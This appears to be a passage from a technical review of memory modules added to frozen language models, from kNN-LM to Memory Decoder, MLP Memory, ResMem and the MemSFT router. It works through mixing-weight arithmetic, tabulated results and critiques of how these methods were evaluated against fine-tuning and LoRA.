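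To predict the next token of a new text, the kNN-LM works as follows:

1. The model computes the hidden state for the text so far.
2. The program finds the k stored states closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024.
3. Each of these neighbours gets a weight of e⁻ᵈ, where d is its squared distance, and the program scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The program adds together the weights of neighbours that have the same next token. The totals form a distribution, p_kNN.
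5. It mixes this with the model's own distribution:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_model

Suppose the text is "The composer of Carmen was" and k is 3. The neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and their next tokens are "Bizet", "Verdi" and "Bizet". Their raw weights are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so p_kNN gives "Bizet" 0.76, "Verdi" 0.24 and every other token zero.

The method helps because a model can often recognise that two passages are alike even when it can't predict how either continues. Khandelwal and colleagues found the largest benefits for rare patterns such as names and facts. They measured the overall effect with perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 20 means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is 1/20. Using a model's own training text as the datastore lowered its perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12.

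A datastore can also adapt a model to a new field. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a datastore of books lowered it to 20.47. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so retrieval closed a little over 60% of the gap. The best weight on the datastore's predictions, λ, was 0.25 when the datastore came from the model's own field and 0.65 when it came from a new one.

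Memorising the text in a network worked much less well than retrieval. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it predicted every token of the training text correctly, then mixed its predictions with the original model's in place of the datastore. Perplexity improved by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for retrieval.

### Replacing the datastore with a small network

Datastores are large and slow to search. One for WikiText-103 takes nearly 500 gigabytes even with GPT-2-small, and the program has to search it at every token. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, train a small transformer to produce the distributions that the search would have produced. The training has three steps:

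1. Build a datastore from the new field's text, as in a kNN-LM.
2. For every position in that same text, retrieve the neighbours and save the resulting p_kNN. This is the teacher distribution.
3. Train the memory to predict the teacher distribution from the preceding text alone.

After that, nobody needs the datastore.

Step 2 needs a correction because the datastore includes the position that the program is looking up, at a distance of zero. In the Carmen example, this self-match would have a raw weight of 1, against 0.55 for the other three neighbours together, so it would take up 64% of the distribution. The teacher would then put most of its probability on the token that came next in the text, which ordinary training already provides. Cao and colleagues therefore drop the nearest neighbour when its stored state exactly matches the query.

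The loss at each position combines the teacher with the actual next token y:

loss = β × KL(p_kNN ‖ p_memory) + (1 − β) × (−log p_memory(y))

The KL term is the divergence from the teacher's distribution, and the other term is the usual cross-entropy loss. β is 0.5 in all of the experiments, so the loss is lowest when the memory predicts the average of the teacher's distribution and one that gives the actual next token a probability of 1. If the teacher gives "Bizet" 0.76 and "Verdi" 0.24, and the text continues with "Bizet", the best prediction is 0.88 for "Bizet" and 0.12 for "Verdi".

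The teacher distributions are much more concentrated than a language model's own. With GPT-2-large, their top token had an average probability of 93%. A memory trained on such targets tends to be very confident, which matters when its predictions are mixed with the backbone's.

### How the mixing weight decides the outcome

Memory Decoder uses the same λ at every token. For example, suppose there are three possible tokens:

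| Token | Backbone | Memory | Mixed, λ = 0.1 | Mixed, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.545 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.840 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.055 |

The backbone's choice, A, still wins when the weight λ is 0.1. B overtakes it at about 0.26, and at 0.9 the backbone has little effect on the prediction.

Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, give the general condition. The memory's token wins when

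λ × (memory's lead for its token) > (1 − λ) × (backbone's lead for its own)

where a lead is the difference between the two tokens' probabilities. A lead can't exceed 1, so a completely confident memory overrides the backbone whenever λ is above 0.5, however sure the backbone is. At a λ of 0.1, the same rule lets the memory change the top choice only when the backbone's lead is below about 0.11. A memory that is confidently wrong about an unrelated prompt therefore does little harm at 0.1 and a great deal at 0.9.

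Even modest weights can damage other abilities. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three frozen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They considered weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity in the datastore's own field, and then kept those settings for every other task. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

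| Datastore | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, maths textbooks | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63 | 7.90 | 14.8 |
| Wikipedia, news and reviews | 9.74 | 8.75 | 12.1 |
| Maths textbooks | 11.33 | 7.23 | 13.5 |

Each datastore improved predictions in its own field and worsened them in the other. Both datastores, including the one made of mathematics textbooks, lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop was smaller for Llama-3-8B, whose score fell from 45.7% to 44.3% with the Wikipedia datastore. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score did not fall, but with the settings used for it, the datastores barely changed its predictions.

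Geng and colleagues examined individual failures and found that retrieval often matched only part of a question. When a question asked for an actor who had appeared in two television series, the retrieved neighbours named actors from only one of them. A trained memory model might not fail in the same way, although it is trained to imitate a datastore.

### Memory Decoder on Wikipedia text

Cao and colleagues compared their method with further training of the whole model on WikiText-103, and with LoRA at a similar number of trained parameters. A single memory of 124 million parameters served all four sizes of GPT-2. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better:

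| Method | Small (124M) | Medium (345M) | Large (774M) | XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.89 | 18.29 | 15.80 | 14.39 |
| kNN-LM | 15.62 | 12.95 | 12.21 | 11.30 |
| Full domain training | 14.76 | 12.78 | 11.10 | 10.16 |
| LoRA | 18.63 | 13.88 | 11.77 | 10.67 |
| Memory Decoder | 13.36 | 12.25 | 11.53 | 10.93 |

The memory gave the best result on the two smaller models, while full domain training did best on the two larger ones. The memory beat the datastore search it was trained to imitate on all four. LoRA also beat the memory on the largest model, although Cao and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the other parameter-efficient ones. A memory of 774 million parameters reached a perplexity of 10.28 on the largest model, closing most of the remaining gap.

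The comparison on the smallest model favors the memory, because adding it doubles the number of parameters. A control that instead mixed in a second GPT-2-small, given ordinary training on the same text, lowered the smallest model's perplexity to 15.95 and the largest model's to 12.30. So most of the improvement came from averaging with a second model trained on the field's text, and the retrieval-based training added the rest.

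The memory's improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from having a larger teacher. The teacher distributions in the main experiment came from a fine-tuned GPT-2-xl, but with a teacher built from GPT-2-small, the smallest model still reached 14.01.

Cao and colleagues also trained 0.5-billion-parameter memories on clinical notes, financial news and Canadian refugee decisions, and attached them to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes. Average perplexity fell from 14.30 to 4.06 with the 0.5-billion-parameter backbone, and from 5.85 to 3.46 with the 72-billion-parameter one. With the memory attached, a backbone 144 times as large lowered perplexity by only 0.6, which suggests that the predictions came mostly from the memory. The candidate values for λ were 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, all high enough that the mixture would often follow the memory over the backbone when the memory gave one token a high probability.

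### The nine-task test of general ability

Cao and colleagues used nine classification tests, without worked examples, to check whether the memory preserved the model's other abilities. The tests cover review sentiment, partisan news, text topics, and whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the average and the three tests that affect it most: Yahoo topics, partisan news, and CB, a small test of sentence pairs.

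| Method | Average of nine | Yahoo topics | Partisan news | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.45 | 49.40 | 63.75 | 41.07 |
| Full domain training | 60.84 | 24.40 | 36.04 | 50.00 |
| LoRA | 67.28 | 49.46 | 64.14 | 39.28 |
| Memory Decoder | 69.79 | 49.37 | 64.15 | 57.14 |

At first sight, full domain training caused heavy forgetting, while the memory even improved general ability. Both impressions are partly wrong.

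The loss from full training comes mostly from Yahoo topics and partisan news, and much of it is an artefact of the scoring. The scoring rule divides each label's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt. Training on Wikipedia made words such as "politics" more likely after the generic prompt, which lowered their scores even when the model still favoured them. With plain probabilities, GPT-2-small lost only 3.7 points on Yahoo topics and 3.1 on partisan news, instead of 25 or more on each. Using these smaller losses would cut the average drop from 6.6 points to about 1.5. Cao and colleagues report the artefact in their appendix, but their main comparison uses the original scores.

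The memory's gain comes mostly from CB. Without CB, its average is only 0.6 points above the original model's. The CB scores are consistent with a test of 56 questions, in which case the 16-point gain would be nine questions.

A more serious problem is that Cao and colleagues tuned λ separately for each of the nine tests, using that test's validation data. The chosen values ranged from 0.05, for customer reviews, to 0.60. On WikiText, the best λ for GPT-2-small was 0.80. The good perplexity and general scores therefore came from different mixtures, and nobody showed that one mixture could produce both. Tuning also limits how badly the memory can score, because where it hurts, the search can set λ near zero and recover the original model. A user who types an arbitrary question has no validation set for tuning λ.

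This makes the nine tests weak evidence of retention. They show that for each task there was a weight at which the memory did little or no harm, but a fixed weight chosen for the new field might still cause the kind of losses Geng and colleagues found. The tests also require only a choice between labels, whereas instruction following and long answers usually decline first.

### MLP Memory

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of teacher and loss, but its memory takes the backbone's hidden state as input instead of the text. This hidden state comes from about 70% of the way up the network and passes through a stack of feedforward layers. The memory doesn't need attention because the hidden state already summarises the preceding words. But each memory works only with the backbone whose hidden states it was trained on.

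Wei and colleagues tested a memory of 1 billion parameters on Mistral-7B. Training the memory on Wikipedia raised the average score on five question-answering tests from 32.1 to 36.1, while further training of all the model's weights lowered it to 30.5. On the same nine classification tests as before, a memory trained on a broader mixture of text raised the average from 67.9 to 73.1, and full training raised it to 70.6. Full training therefore doesn't always cause the large drop on these nine tests that it caused in the GPT-2 experiment. They again tuned λ for each task.

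Han and colleagues have since tested the design independently. They point out that the memory is trained without the backbone's predictions, so it cannot learn when the backbone is already right. Their alternative, ResMem, adds the memory's output to the backbone's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Training then lowers the loss of the combined prediction, so positions where the backbone already matches the target barely change the memory. ResMem also uses a different teacher, which is the same frozen model with relevant passages in its prompt.

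A confident backbone is harder to override when logits are added than when probabilities are averaged. Suppose the backbone gives one token a probability of 0.999 and a second token 0.001, and the memory has a weight of 0.6 in both designs. With averaging, the memory can reverse the choice if it favours the second token by about 5 to 1. In ResMem, which adds logits, the target the memory was trained on has to favour the second token by about 100 to 1, assuming the memory fits that target perfectly.

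Han and colleagues trained both kinds of memory for one pass through English Wikipedia and attached them to Mistral-7B. On 38,627 questions from five datasets, ResMem corrected 11% more of Mistral's wrong answers than MLP Memory did and turned 21% fewer of its right answers into wrong ones. Memory Decoder scored below both when all three learned from the same teacher. ResMem still made some right answers wrong, and its weight was also tuned for each dataset.

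The overall gains were small. ResMem did best, raising the average F1 score from 32.8 to 34.5. MLP Memory gained less, although the original MLP Memory paper reported a gain of about 4 points on a similar set of questions with the same backbone. That paper trained the memory for longer and used different metrics on some questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the benefit may be smaller than the first results suggested.

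### Memories with billions of parameters

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained general-purpose memories of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They attached these to Pythia models, a family built for research, and averaged the results of 17 tests:

| Configuration | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 32.76 |
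| Pythia-1.4B with a 1.4B memory | 2.8B | 34.36 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 33.89 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 36.30 |
| Pythia-410M with a 6.9B memory | 7.3B | 37.34 |
| Pythia-12B | 12B | 37.24 |

A frozen backbone of 410 million parameters with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory slightly outperformed a model of 12 billion. Most of that score probably comes from the memory, which is itself a complete language model. Its training started from the finished Pythia-6.9B and continued for another 300 billion tokens, so it had seen about twice as much text as any of the plain Pythia models.

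The mixing weights support this reading. Wei and colleagues tuned the weight λ for each test that had validation data, and the chosen values ranged from 0 to 1. At a weight of 1, which they used for several question-answering tests, the mixture excludes the frozen model's predictions. With the 2.8-billion-parameter pair, the weight for LogiQA, a reasoning test, was 0, yet the reported score rose from 21.66 to 21.97. At that weight the mixture is identical to the frozen model, so a change of that size is just variation between runs.

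The results don't depend on one precise weight, though. On six of the tests, Wei and colleagues tried 20 weights above zero for each of three model sizes. In 17 of the 18 combinations of test and model size, all 20 weights beat the backbone alone. This is better evidence than the tuned averages, but it comes from a memory trained on the same broad text as the backbone. A specialised memory could more easily do harm on unrelated questions.

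For specialised knowledge, Wei and colleagues trained memories of 1.7 billion parameters on biology, law and finance, and attached them to Qwen3 base models, which are models that have not been turned into assistants. The scores are averages of one benchmark from each field:

| Qwen3 backbone | Original | Full domain training | LoRA | Retrieved text in the prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
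| 0.6B | 15.65 | 14.41 | 17.00 | 14.05 | 25.53 |
| 1.7B | 19.84 | 20.91 | 25.43 | 24.77 | 29.48 |
| 4B | 23.31 | 25.15 | 25.08 | 26.70 | 33.30 |
| 8B | 27.00 | 29.68 | 27.10 | 31.81 | 36.09 |
| 14B | 27.90 | not tested | not tested | 31.63 | 37.89 |

The memory had the highest average at every size, largely because of its biology scores. With the 8-billion-parameter backbone, it raised the biology score from 4.8 to 20.0, while no other method got above 10. On law and finance alone, the memory and retrieved text were practically equal, averaging 44.1 and 43.8, while full training averaged 39.6. Full training lowered the finance score from 43.5 to 40.0 even though the training text was about finance, which suggests that the training settings were poor or that the model became worse at answering in the required form.

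These domain experiments measured learning but not retention, because every benchmark came from one of the three fields. They do include a good control for the training method, in which Wei and colleagues mixed the same 8-billion-parameter backbone with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had received ordinary training on the same text. The law score rose from 32.7 to 38.0 with this model and to 41.9 with the memory. In biology, the score was 11.3 with the ordinary model and 20.0 with the memory. The retrieval-based loss therefore helped in both fields, though in law more than half of the gain came from mixing in an ordinary specialist model.

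The same loss also makes a memory better at reproducing its training data. Given the first eight tokens of an answer from the biology training set, the memory reproduced the next 16 exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinarily trained model. On another test, which hid a four-word phrase, the figures were 56.5% and 22.6%. Wei and colleagues present this as a way to trace knowledge to its source, but it would be a disadvantage when training a memory on confidential text, such as patient records.

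### Why the tokenizer matters

One trained memory can serve many backbones if they all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The mixture adds the two models' probabilities for each token, so each vocabulary entry must stand for the same token in both models. Wang and colleagues rely on this ability to reuse a memory in MemSFT, which applies the design to finished assistants.

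Suppose the backbone splits "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful", and the memory splits it into "unhelp" and "ful". After "un", the backbone assigns a probability to "help". The memory has no matching prediction, because it produces "unhelp" in one step. Even if both vocabularies contain the same word, it may be entry 500 in one and entry 9,000 in the other. A shared tokenizer removes both problems, whatever the sizes of the two models.

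To move a memory to a different tokenizer, developers replace its first layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, and its last layer, which converts the final hidden state into predictions. The layers in between keep their trained weights. Developers then train the memory further on teacher distributions built with the new tokenizer.

Cao and colleagues used 10% of the original training budget to move their Qwen2.5 memories to Llama models. With Llama-3-8B, the average perplexity over the three fields fell from 7.51 to 4.23, compared with 4.73 for LoRA. LoRA was better on the legal text.

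Wei and colleagues used 20% of the standard budget to move their Qwen3 memories to two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models:

| Model | Biology | Law | Finance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, original | 3.9 | 6.4 | 48.4 | 19.6 |
| OLMo-2, full domain training | 9.5 | 23.0 | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| OLMo-2, transferred memory | 8.0 | 14.9 | 48.6 | 23.8 |
| OLMo-3, original | 6.4 | 13.2 | 36.4 | 18.7 |
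| OLMo-3, full domain training | 13.7 | 20.3 | 38.9 | 24.3 |
| OLMo-3, transferred memory | 8.2 | 22.4 | 48.8 | 26.4 |

The transferred memory improved every score and had the best average for both models. But full training improved biology more on both models and law much more on OLMo-2, where its average was lower only because its finance score collapsed. With the full training budget, the memory's average on OLMo-2 rose from 23.8 to 27.3, so the transfer, with its smaller budget, fell well short of what the memory could achieve.

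### The cost of running and training a memory

Both models must run to generate each token. In a test by Cao and colleagues, adding a 0.5-billion-parameter memory made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model take 1.28 times as long as it did alone. Putting retrieved text in the prompt took 1.51 times as long, and searching a datastore took 2.17 times as long. MLP Memory made a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.2 times as long.

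These figures depend on the relative sizes of the two models and on the hardware. The same small memory would add proportionally much less computation to a 72-billion-parameter backbone. With Pythia-410M and the 6.9-billion-parameter memory, nearly all of the computation is in the memory. Full fine-tuning and a merged LoRA have no such overhead.

Building the teacher distributions takes the most computation in training. A text of N tokens needs N searches through N entries, so without shortcuts, doubling the text quadruples the work. For their general memories, Wei and colleagues searched a collection of 207 billion tokens, so they compressed each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256 and divided the index among many processors.

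Even small collections take considerable storage. Han and colleagues needed 602 GiB to build a datastore and teacher distributions for about 1/64 of English Wikipedia. ResMem's teacher, which reads retrieved passages, needed 32 GiB. In either case the developer needs this storage only once per field and can delete the files afterwards.

### A memory for a 397-billion-parameter model

The largest model given such a memory is Intern-S2-Preview-397B, a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Intern-S2-Preview*, Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a 4-billion-parameter biology memory, which increased the model's size by about 1%. They built the datastore from answers to a set of biology questions, so the memory learned both the facts and how to answer such questions. A router sets the mixing weight λ at each token, so researchers don't have to choose one weight per task.

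Adding the memory raised the average score on the 21 tasks of Biology-Instructions, a benchmark about DNA, RNA and protein sequences, from 56.9 to 60.3. The backbone was already unusually strong on this benchmark, where the best of the seven competing models scored 13.9. Scores rose on 14 tasks and fell on seven, including four of the five that concern only proteins. The largest gain was on predicting which stretches of DNA interact, from 22.5 to 38.5. The score on protein stability under heat fell from 58.4 to 54.0. Adding knowledge of a field can therefore weaken particular skills within it, even when the backbone is frozen.

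Bai and colleagues also tested the combined model on six benchmarks outside the biology set, covering general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and scientific images. They describe the results as close to the frozen backbone's but show them only in a chart, so small losses are hard to judge. The original model scored 74.4 on a test of following complex instructions, but they left that test out of the comparison with the combined model. They also did not include a fine-tuned version of the 397-billion-parameter model, which would be very expensive to produce. The experiment therefore shows that a small memory can still improve a very large and already specialised model, but it does not show that fine-tuning would have done more damage.

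## Deciding token by token when the added module should count

A single mixing weight has to work for both a question about DNA and a request for a 200-word summary. MemSFT, published in July 2026, replaces it with a router that sets the weight for each token. In the published tests, the router gave the memory nearly full control over the key parts of specialised answers and almost none over general answers. The router learned this split from examples of both kinds of text, so the design doesn't guarantee it, and the router could fail on text that resembles neither.

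### How the router works

Wang and colleagues start with two finished models: a Qwen3 assistant as the backbone, and a domain memory trained to imitate retrieval from that field's questions and answers. They freeze both and train only the router. For each token, the system works as follows:

1. The backbone and the memory read the same text, and each produces a hidden state and a next-token distribution.
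2. The program computes the confidence and the entropy of each distribution. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it.
3. A small layer expands these four numbers to 64, and the router combines them with the two hidden states.
4. A two-layer network, 128 numbers wide in the middle, turns the result into λ and 1 − λ.
5. The program averages the two distributions as before, so p_fused = (1 − λ) p_backbone + λ p_memory.

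The hidden states carry information about the subject of the text, and the four extra numbers measure each model's confidence. The router for the 14-billion-parameter backbone has about 1.2 million trained parameters.

Every combination of backbone and field needs its own router. Each router is trained on 15,336 general examples from an NVIDIA instruction dataset, plus examples from its own field: 2,250 for biology, 6,000 for geoscience or 5,610 for law. Training the biology router for the 14-billion-parameter backbone took 1 hour and 44 minutes on one GPU.

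### The signed term in the loss

For a correct next token y, the router's loss is

loss = −log p_fused(y) + 0.2 s λ

where s is −32 if the example comes from the domain and +32 if it is general. The first part rewards good predictions. The second subtracts 6.4λ on domain examples, which pushes λ up, and adds 6.4λ on general ones, which pushes it down.

The signed term is very strong. Suppose that on a general example the backbone gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and the memory gives it 0.9. The first part of the loss alone would favour a λ of 1. With the signed term, the loss is lowest at

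λ = 1/6.4 − 0.01/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.145

For a token in a general example, the best λ is zero unless the memory gives the correct token at least 7.4 times the probability that the backbone does, and even then it is at most 1/6.4, or about 0.16. For a token in a domain example, the best λ is 1 unless the backbone gives the correct token at least 7.4 times the probability that the memory does, and even then it is at least 0.84.

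The loss therefore trains the router mainly to distinguish domain text from general text, and much less to identify which model is right. The router doesn't receive the label, so it has to infer the kind of text from its inputs. Values of λ between 0.16 and 0.84 probably occur at tokens that look similar in both kinds of text, such as ordinary English words.

This can hurt performance within the domain, because the loss pushes the router towards the memory even where the backbone is better. The clearest case is a legal task that requires calculating damages in criminal cases. The 14-billion-parameter backbone scored 95.6 on its own and 78.4 with the legal memory and router. The likely explanation is that a strong push towards the memory weakened a skill the backbone already had, but Wang and colleagues don't publish λ for this task, so this isn't certain.

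### What a small λ guarantees

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. For the mixture,

½ Σ |p_fused − p_backbone| = λ × ½ Σ |p_memory − p_backbone|

so the distance from the backbone is exactly λ times the distance between the two models. If that distance is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, the fused distribution is 0.06 away from the backbone's. Even when the two models disagree completely, no token can gain or lose more than λ in probability.

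This property also limits what the memory can add. The fused probability of a token always lies between the two models' probabilities, so mixing can't make a token likely when both models give it a low probability. *Deep Fusion Memory* (2026), which feeds a memory into the network's internal layers instead, criticises output mixing as "only shallow fusion".

A second guarantee follows from the condition that Han and colleagues gave for the memory's token to win. Let m be the backbone's lead, the gap between its two highest probabilities. The memory's own lead can't exceed 1, so the top token can't change if λ is below m/(1 + m):

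| Backbone's lead, m | Top token is safe if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a program always picks the most likely token and λ stays below this limit throughout, the answer is identical to the backbone's. However, long answers usually contain some near-ties, where even a small λ can change which token is picked.

Sampling makes the guarantee weaker. Drawing a token from the fused distribution is equivalent to drawing it from the memory with probability λ and from the backbone otherwise. Adding up λ over all the tokens in an answer gives an upper bound on the chance that the answer changes. With an average λ of 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, that bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If λ is exactly 0.001 at every token, the chance that at least one token comes from the memory is 63%. The same average could also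 come from a λ of 1 at a single token, which might be the final answer, and 0 at the other 999.

These are worst-case limits. The memory often picks the same token the backbone would have picked, and a different token does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

### Fixed weights compared with the router

Wang and colleagues tested the same biology memory on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant with five fixed weights and with the router. The general average covers MATH-500, IFEval, MMLU-Redux, one test of Chinese exam questions and one of multilingual knowledge.

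| Mixing weight | Biology | General average | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 6.64 | 83.22 | 96.4 |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 6.28 | 83.21 | 96.3 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 6.66 | 79.29 | 94.4 |
| Fixed, 0.3 | 6.94 | 70.95 | 83.6 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 10.51 | 55.18 | 49.7 |
| Fixed, 0.7 | 29.65 | 44.34 | 22.0 |
| Set by the router | 42.92 | 83.62 | 96.5 |

No fixed weight performed nearly as well as the router. At a weight of 0.3, the memory had added almost nothing to the biology score but had already lowered general ability by 12 points. The limit on the top token may explain this. At that weight, the memory can change the backbone's choice only where the backbone's lead is below 0.43. That is too little to correct a confident wrong answer about a DNA sequence, but a long mathematical solution contains many tokens with smaller leads, and the memory can introduce an error at any of them.

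The worst-case limits are pessimistic. At 0.1, the weights add up to 100 over 1,000 tokens, yet the general average did not change.

However, the ablation stops at 0.7 and doesn't test the memory on its own. Each benchmark is either entirely biology or entirely general, so a much simpler program that recognised biology questions and used the memory for the whole answer might have scored just as well. The table shows that one weight for everything works badly, but not that λ has to change from token to token.

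*CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether token-level decisions help. Its router chooses between the original model and a fully fine-tuned copy. One part of the router summarises the question, and another makes a decision at each token. Removing the token-level part lowered the average on three mathematics tests from 58.2% to 49.6%, while general scores fell by less than 1 point. Removing it made little difference in medicine, where the score rose by 0.6 points with one model and fell by 0.4 with the other. Token-level decisions may help most when an answer mixes ordinary sentences with specialised steps, as worked solutions in mathematics do.

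A router also helps less when all the text comes from one source. When Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) attached a memory to GPT-2-large in *Mixture-of-Memories*, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.45 to 9.58 with a tuned fixed weight and to 9.61 with a router. The router did avoid the need to tune a weight.

### Where λ rises and falls

Wang and colleagues published the values of λ for six answers. The first is a geoscience task in which the model estimates the speed of seismic waves at 70 depths. The second asks whether a DNA sequence is a core promoter, a stretch where the cell starts to read a gene. The other four are ordinary benchmark questions. The table gives the average λ for each kind of token:

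| Answer | Ordinary words | Technical terms or formatting | Numbers or final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic wave speeds | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| DNA promoter | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| MATH: alternating sum | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| MATH: complex numbers | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.017 |
| MMLU: narcolepsy | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
| MMLU: climate of Mars | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |

In the seismic answer, λ is 0.08 at the opening "I", 0.38 at "sequence" and close to 1 at most digits of the wave speeds. Digits in the mathematics answers get far lower values, so the weight the router gives the memory at a digit depends at least partly on context.

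The values of λ rise slightly where a mistake would do the most harm. In the solution to the alternating sum 1 − 2 + 3 − … − 100, which equals −50, λ reaches 0.16 at the last digit of the answer. The memory could change that digit only if the backbone's top choice led by less than about 0.19 in probability, which is unlikely for simple arithmetic. But the published λ values for the 91-token solution add up to about 0.65, so if the program sampled its tokens, the chance of a changed answer could be as high as 65% in the worst case.

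Six examples can illustrate the router's behaviour but can't show how often it makes a mistake. None of them tests instruction following.

### Gates trained only on the new task

In 2025, Song, Xue and colleagues, in *Interweaving Memories of a Siamese Large Language Model*, introduced an earlier design called IMSM, which learns when to use the original model without any general examples. It runs one model in two ways, with and without a fine-tuned module such as a LoRA, and so gets two final hidden states for each token. A trained gate then combines them:

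h = g ∘ h_original + (1 − g) ∘ h_tuned

The gate g has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in the hidden state, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Unlike with λ, a high value gives more weight to the original model. The gate is query-aware because its inputs include the average hidden states over the user's question as well as the two states for the current token. The model's output layer turns the combined state into a prediction.

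The guarantees above don't apply to this design, because it mixes hidden states instead of probabilities. Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the tuned version gives A one chance in ten billion and B nearly all the probability. Averaging the probabilities with a weight of 0.1 on the tuned version gives A 0.81 and B 0.19. If the gate puts the same weight on the tuned hidden state throughout, B becomes more likely, at about 0.58. A module that produces extreme probabilities can therefore change which token is most likely, even at a low weight.

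Song and colleagues train the module and the gate together on the new task alone, so the gate is never directly trained to favor the original state on unrelated questions. The model still lost less general knowledge than with the module alone. After they trained a Llama 3.1 assistant on school mathematics, its score on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 76.4 to 65.9 with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, but only to 75.5 with IMSM. On WebQ, another question set, its score fell from 41.8 to 32.8 with DoRA and 40.3 with IMSM.

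It isn't clear that the gate's decisions explain the benefit. With a different model, ChatGLM3, the average on four general tests was 52.2 before training, 49.0 after training with LoRA and 50.6 with IMSM. Two simpler versions did better than the full design. One left the question out of the gate and averaged 51.6, and the other had no gate, just added the two states together, and averaged 52.0. The full gate did best with two other kinds of module, but much of the benefit seems to come from including the original state at all.

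Ki and colleagues also train their router without general data. They label a token 1 if the original model's top prediction is wrong and the expert's is right, and 0 if the original model's is right. The router learns to predict these labels, and their method smooths its output over successive tokens. Unlike MemSFT, their method has a cut-off. If the smoothed value is below 0.35, it sets λ to exactly 0, so that token comes from the original model's unchanged distribution.

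This router appears much less selective than MemSFT's, judging by the MemSFT traces. It called the expert on 31% to 46% of tokens in the expert's field and on 20% to 38% of tokens in general tests. It still preserved general abilities well in most settings. A Llama model trained on mathematics lost 14.5 points of general ability, a fixed half-and-half mixture lost 7.0, and the routed pair lost 0.5.

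The weak selectivity mattered more in finance. The expert's MMLU score fell from 54.2% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. The router raised it to 46.9%, which still left a considerable loss of 7.3 points. Without general examples, how much ability a routed system keeps depends partly on how badly the expert is damaged.

### Inputs unlike the router's training data

MemSFT's retention depends on general data as well as on frozen weights. Its router trains on 15,336 general examples, which contain about 15.5 million tokens, and on biology examples containing 0.6 million. Plain SFT and LoRA, the main methods it is compared with, train only on the domain data. The general examples never change the backbone, but they train the router to recognize text where the added module should not count. Fine-tuning can use such examples too.

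They also limit what the router has learned. A MATH-500 problem probably resembles many of the general examples, but a table of laboratory measurements or a string of chemical symbols may look more like the biology or geoscience data. The router could then give the memory a high λ on a subject the memory wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues didn't test such cases.

Studies of a related problem suggest that routers may not help on unfamiliar tasks. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) examined routers that choose one of several language models for a whole prompt. They left each family of tasks out of the training data in turn and tested the router on it. On one benchmark, which rewards correct answers and penalises cost, a router that compared prompts by meaning scored 0.6615, no better than the 0.6618 from always using the best single model. A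 version that compared prompts by a language model's hidden states scored 0.7007, which is mildly encouraging for MemSFT because its router also uses hidden states. *SeLMRoute* (2026) reports that a router can carry over to new datasets, but that it can't learn from other fields how well each model performs in a completely unseen one.

A router can also fail when the memory changes. Lu and colleagues trained a router with an empty or nearly empty memory, then filled the memory with facts. The router continued to give it little weight, and scores on three question-answering tests rose by only 0.75 to 1.23 points. With a separate rule deciding when to use the same memory, scores rose by 7.87 to 8.86 points.

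The hardest inputs may be those that need both models at once, such as a request for a seismic profile with every number written out in words. In the published trace, λ is close to 1 at nearly all the digits, so the memory would control the tokens where the instruction applies. No benchmark in the MemSFT experiments combines a specialised question with this kind of instruction.

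## Direct comparisons of a frozen model plus memory with full and low-rank fine-tuning

The MemSFT experiments are the most direct test so far of a frozen assistant with a memory against full fine-tuning and LoRA. Wang and colleagues applied all three methods to the same data in biology, geoscience and law. In every field and at every model size, the frozen assistant learned about as much as the fully fine-tuned one and kept nearly all of its general ability, while the other two methods usually lost a great deal. The size of the advantage is less certain, because LoRA ran at a single setting, the paper gives no learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the memory is an extra model with 8 billion parameters.

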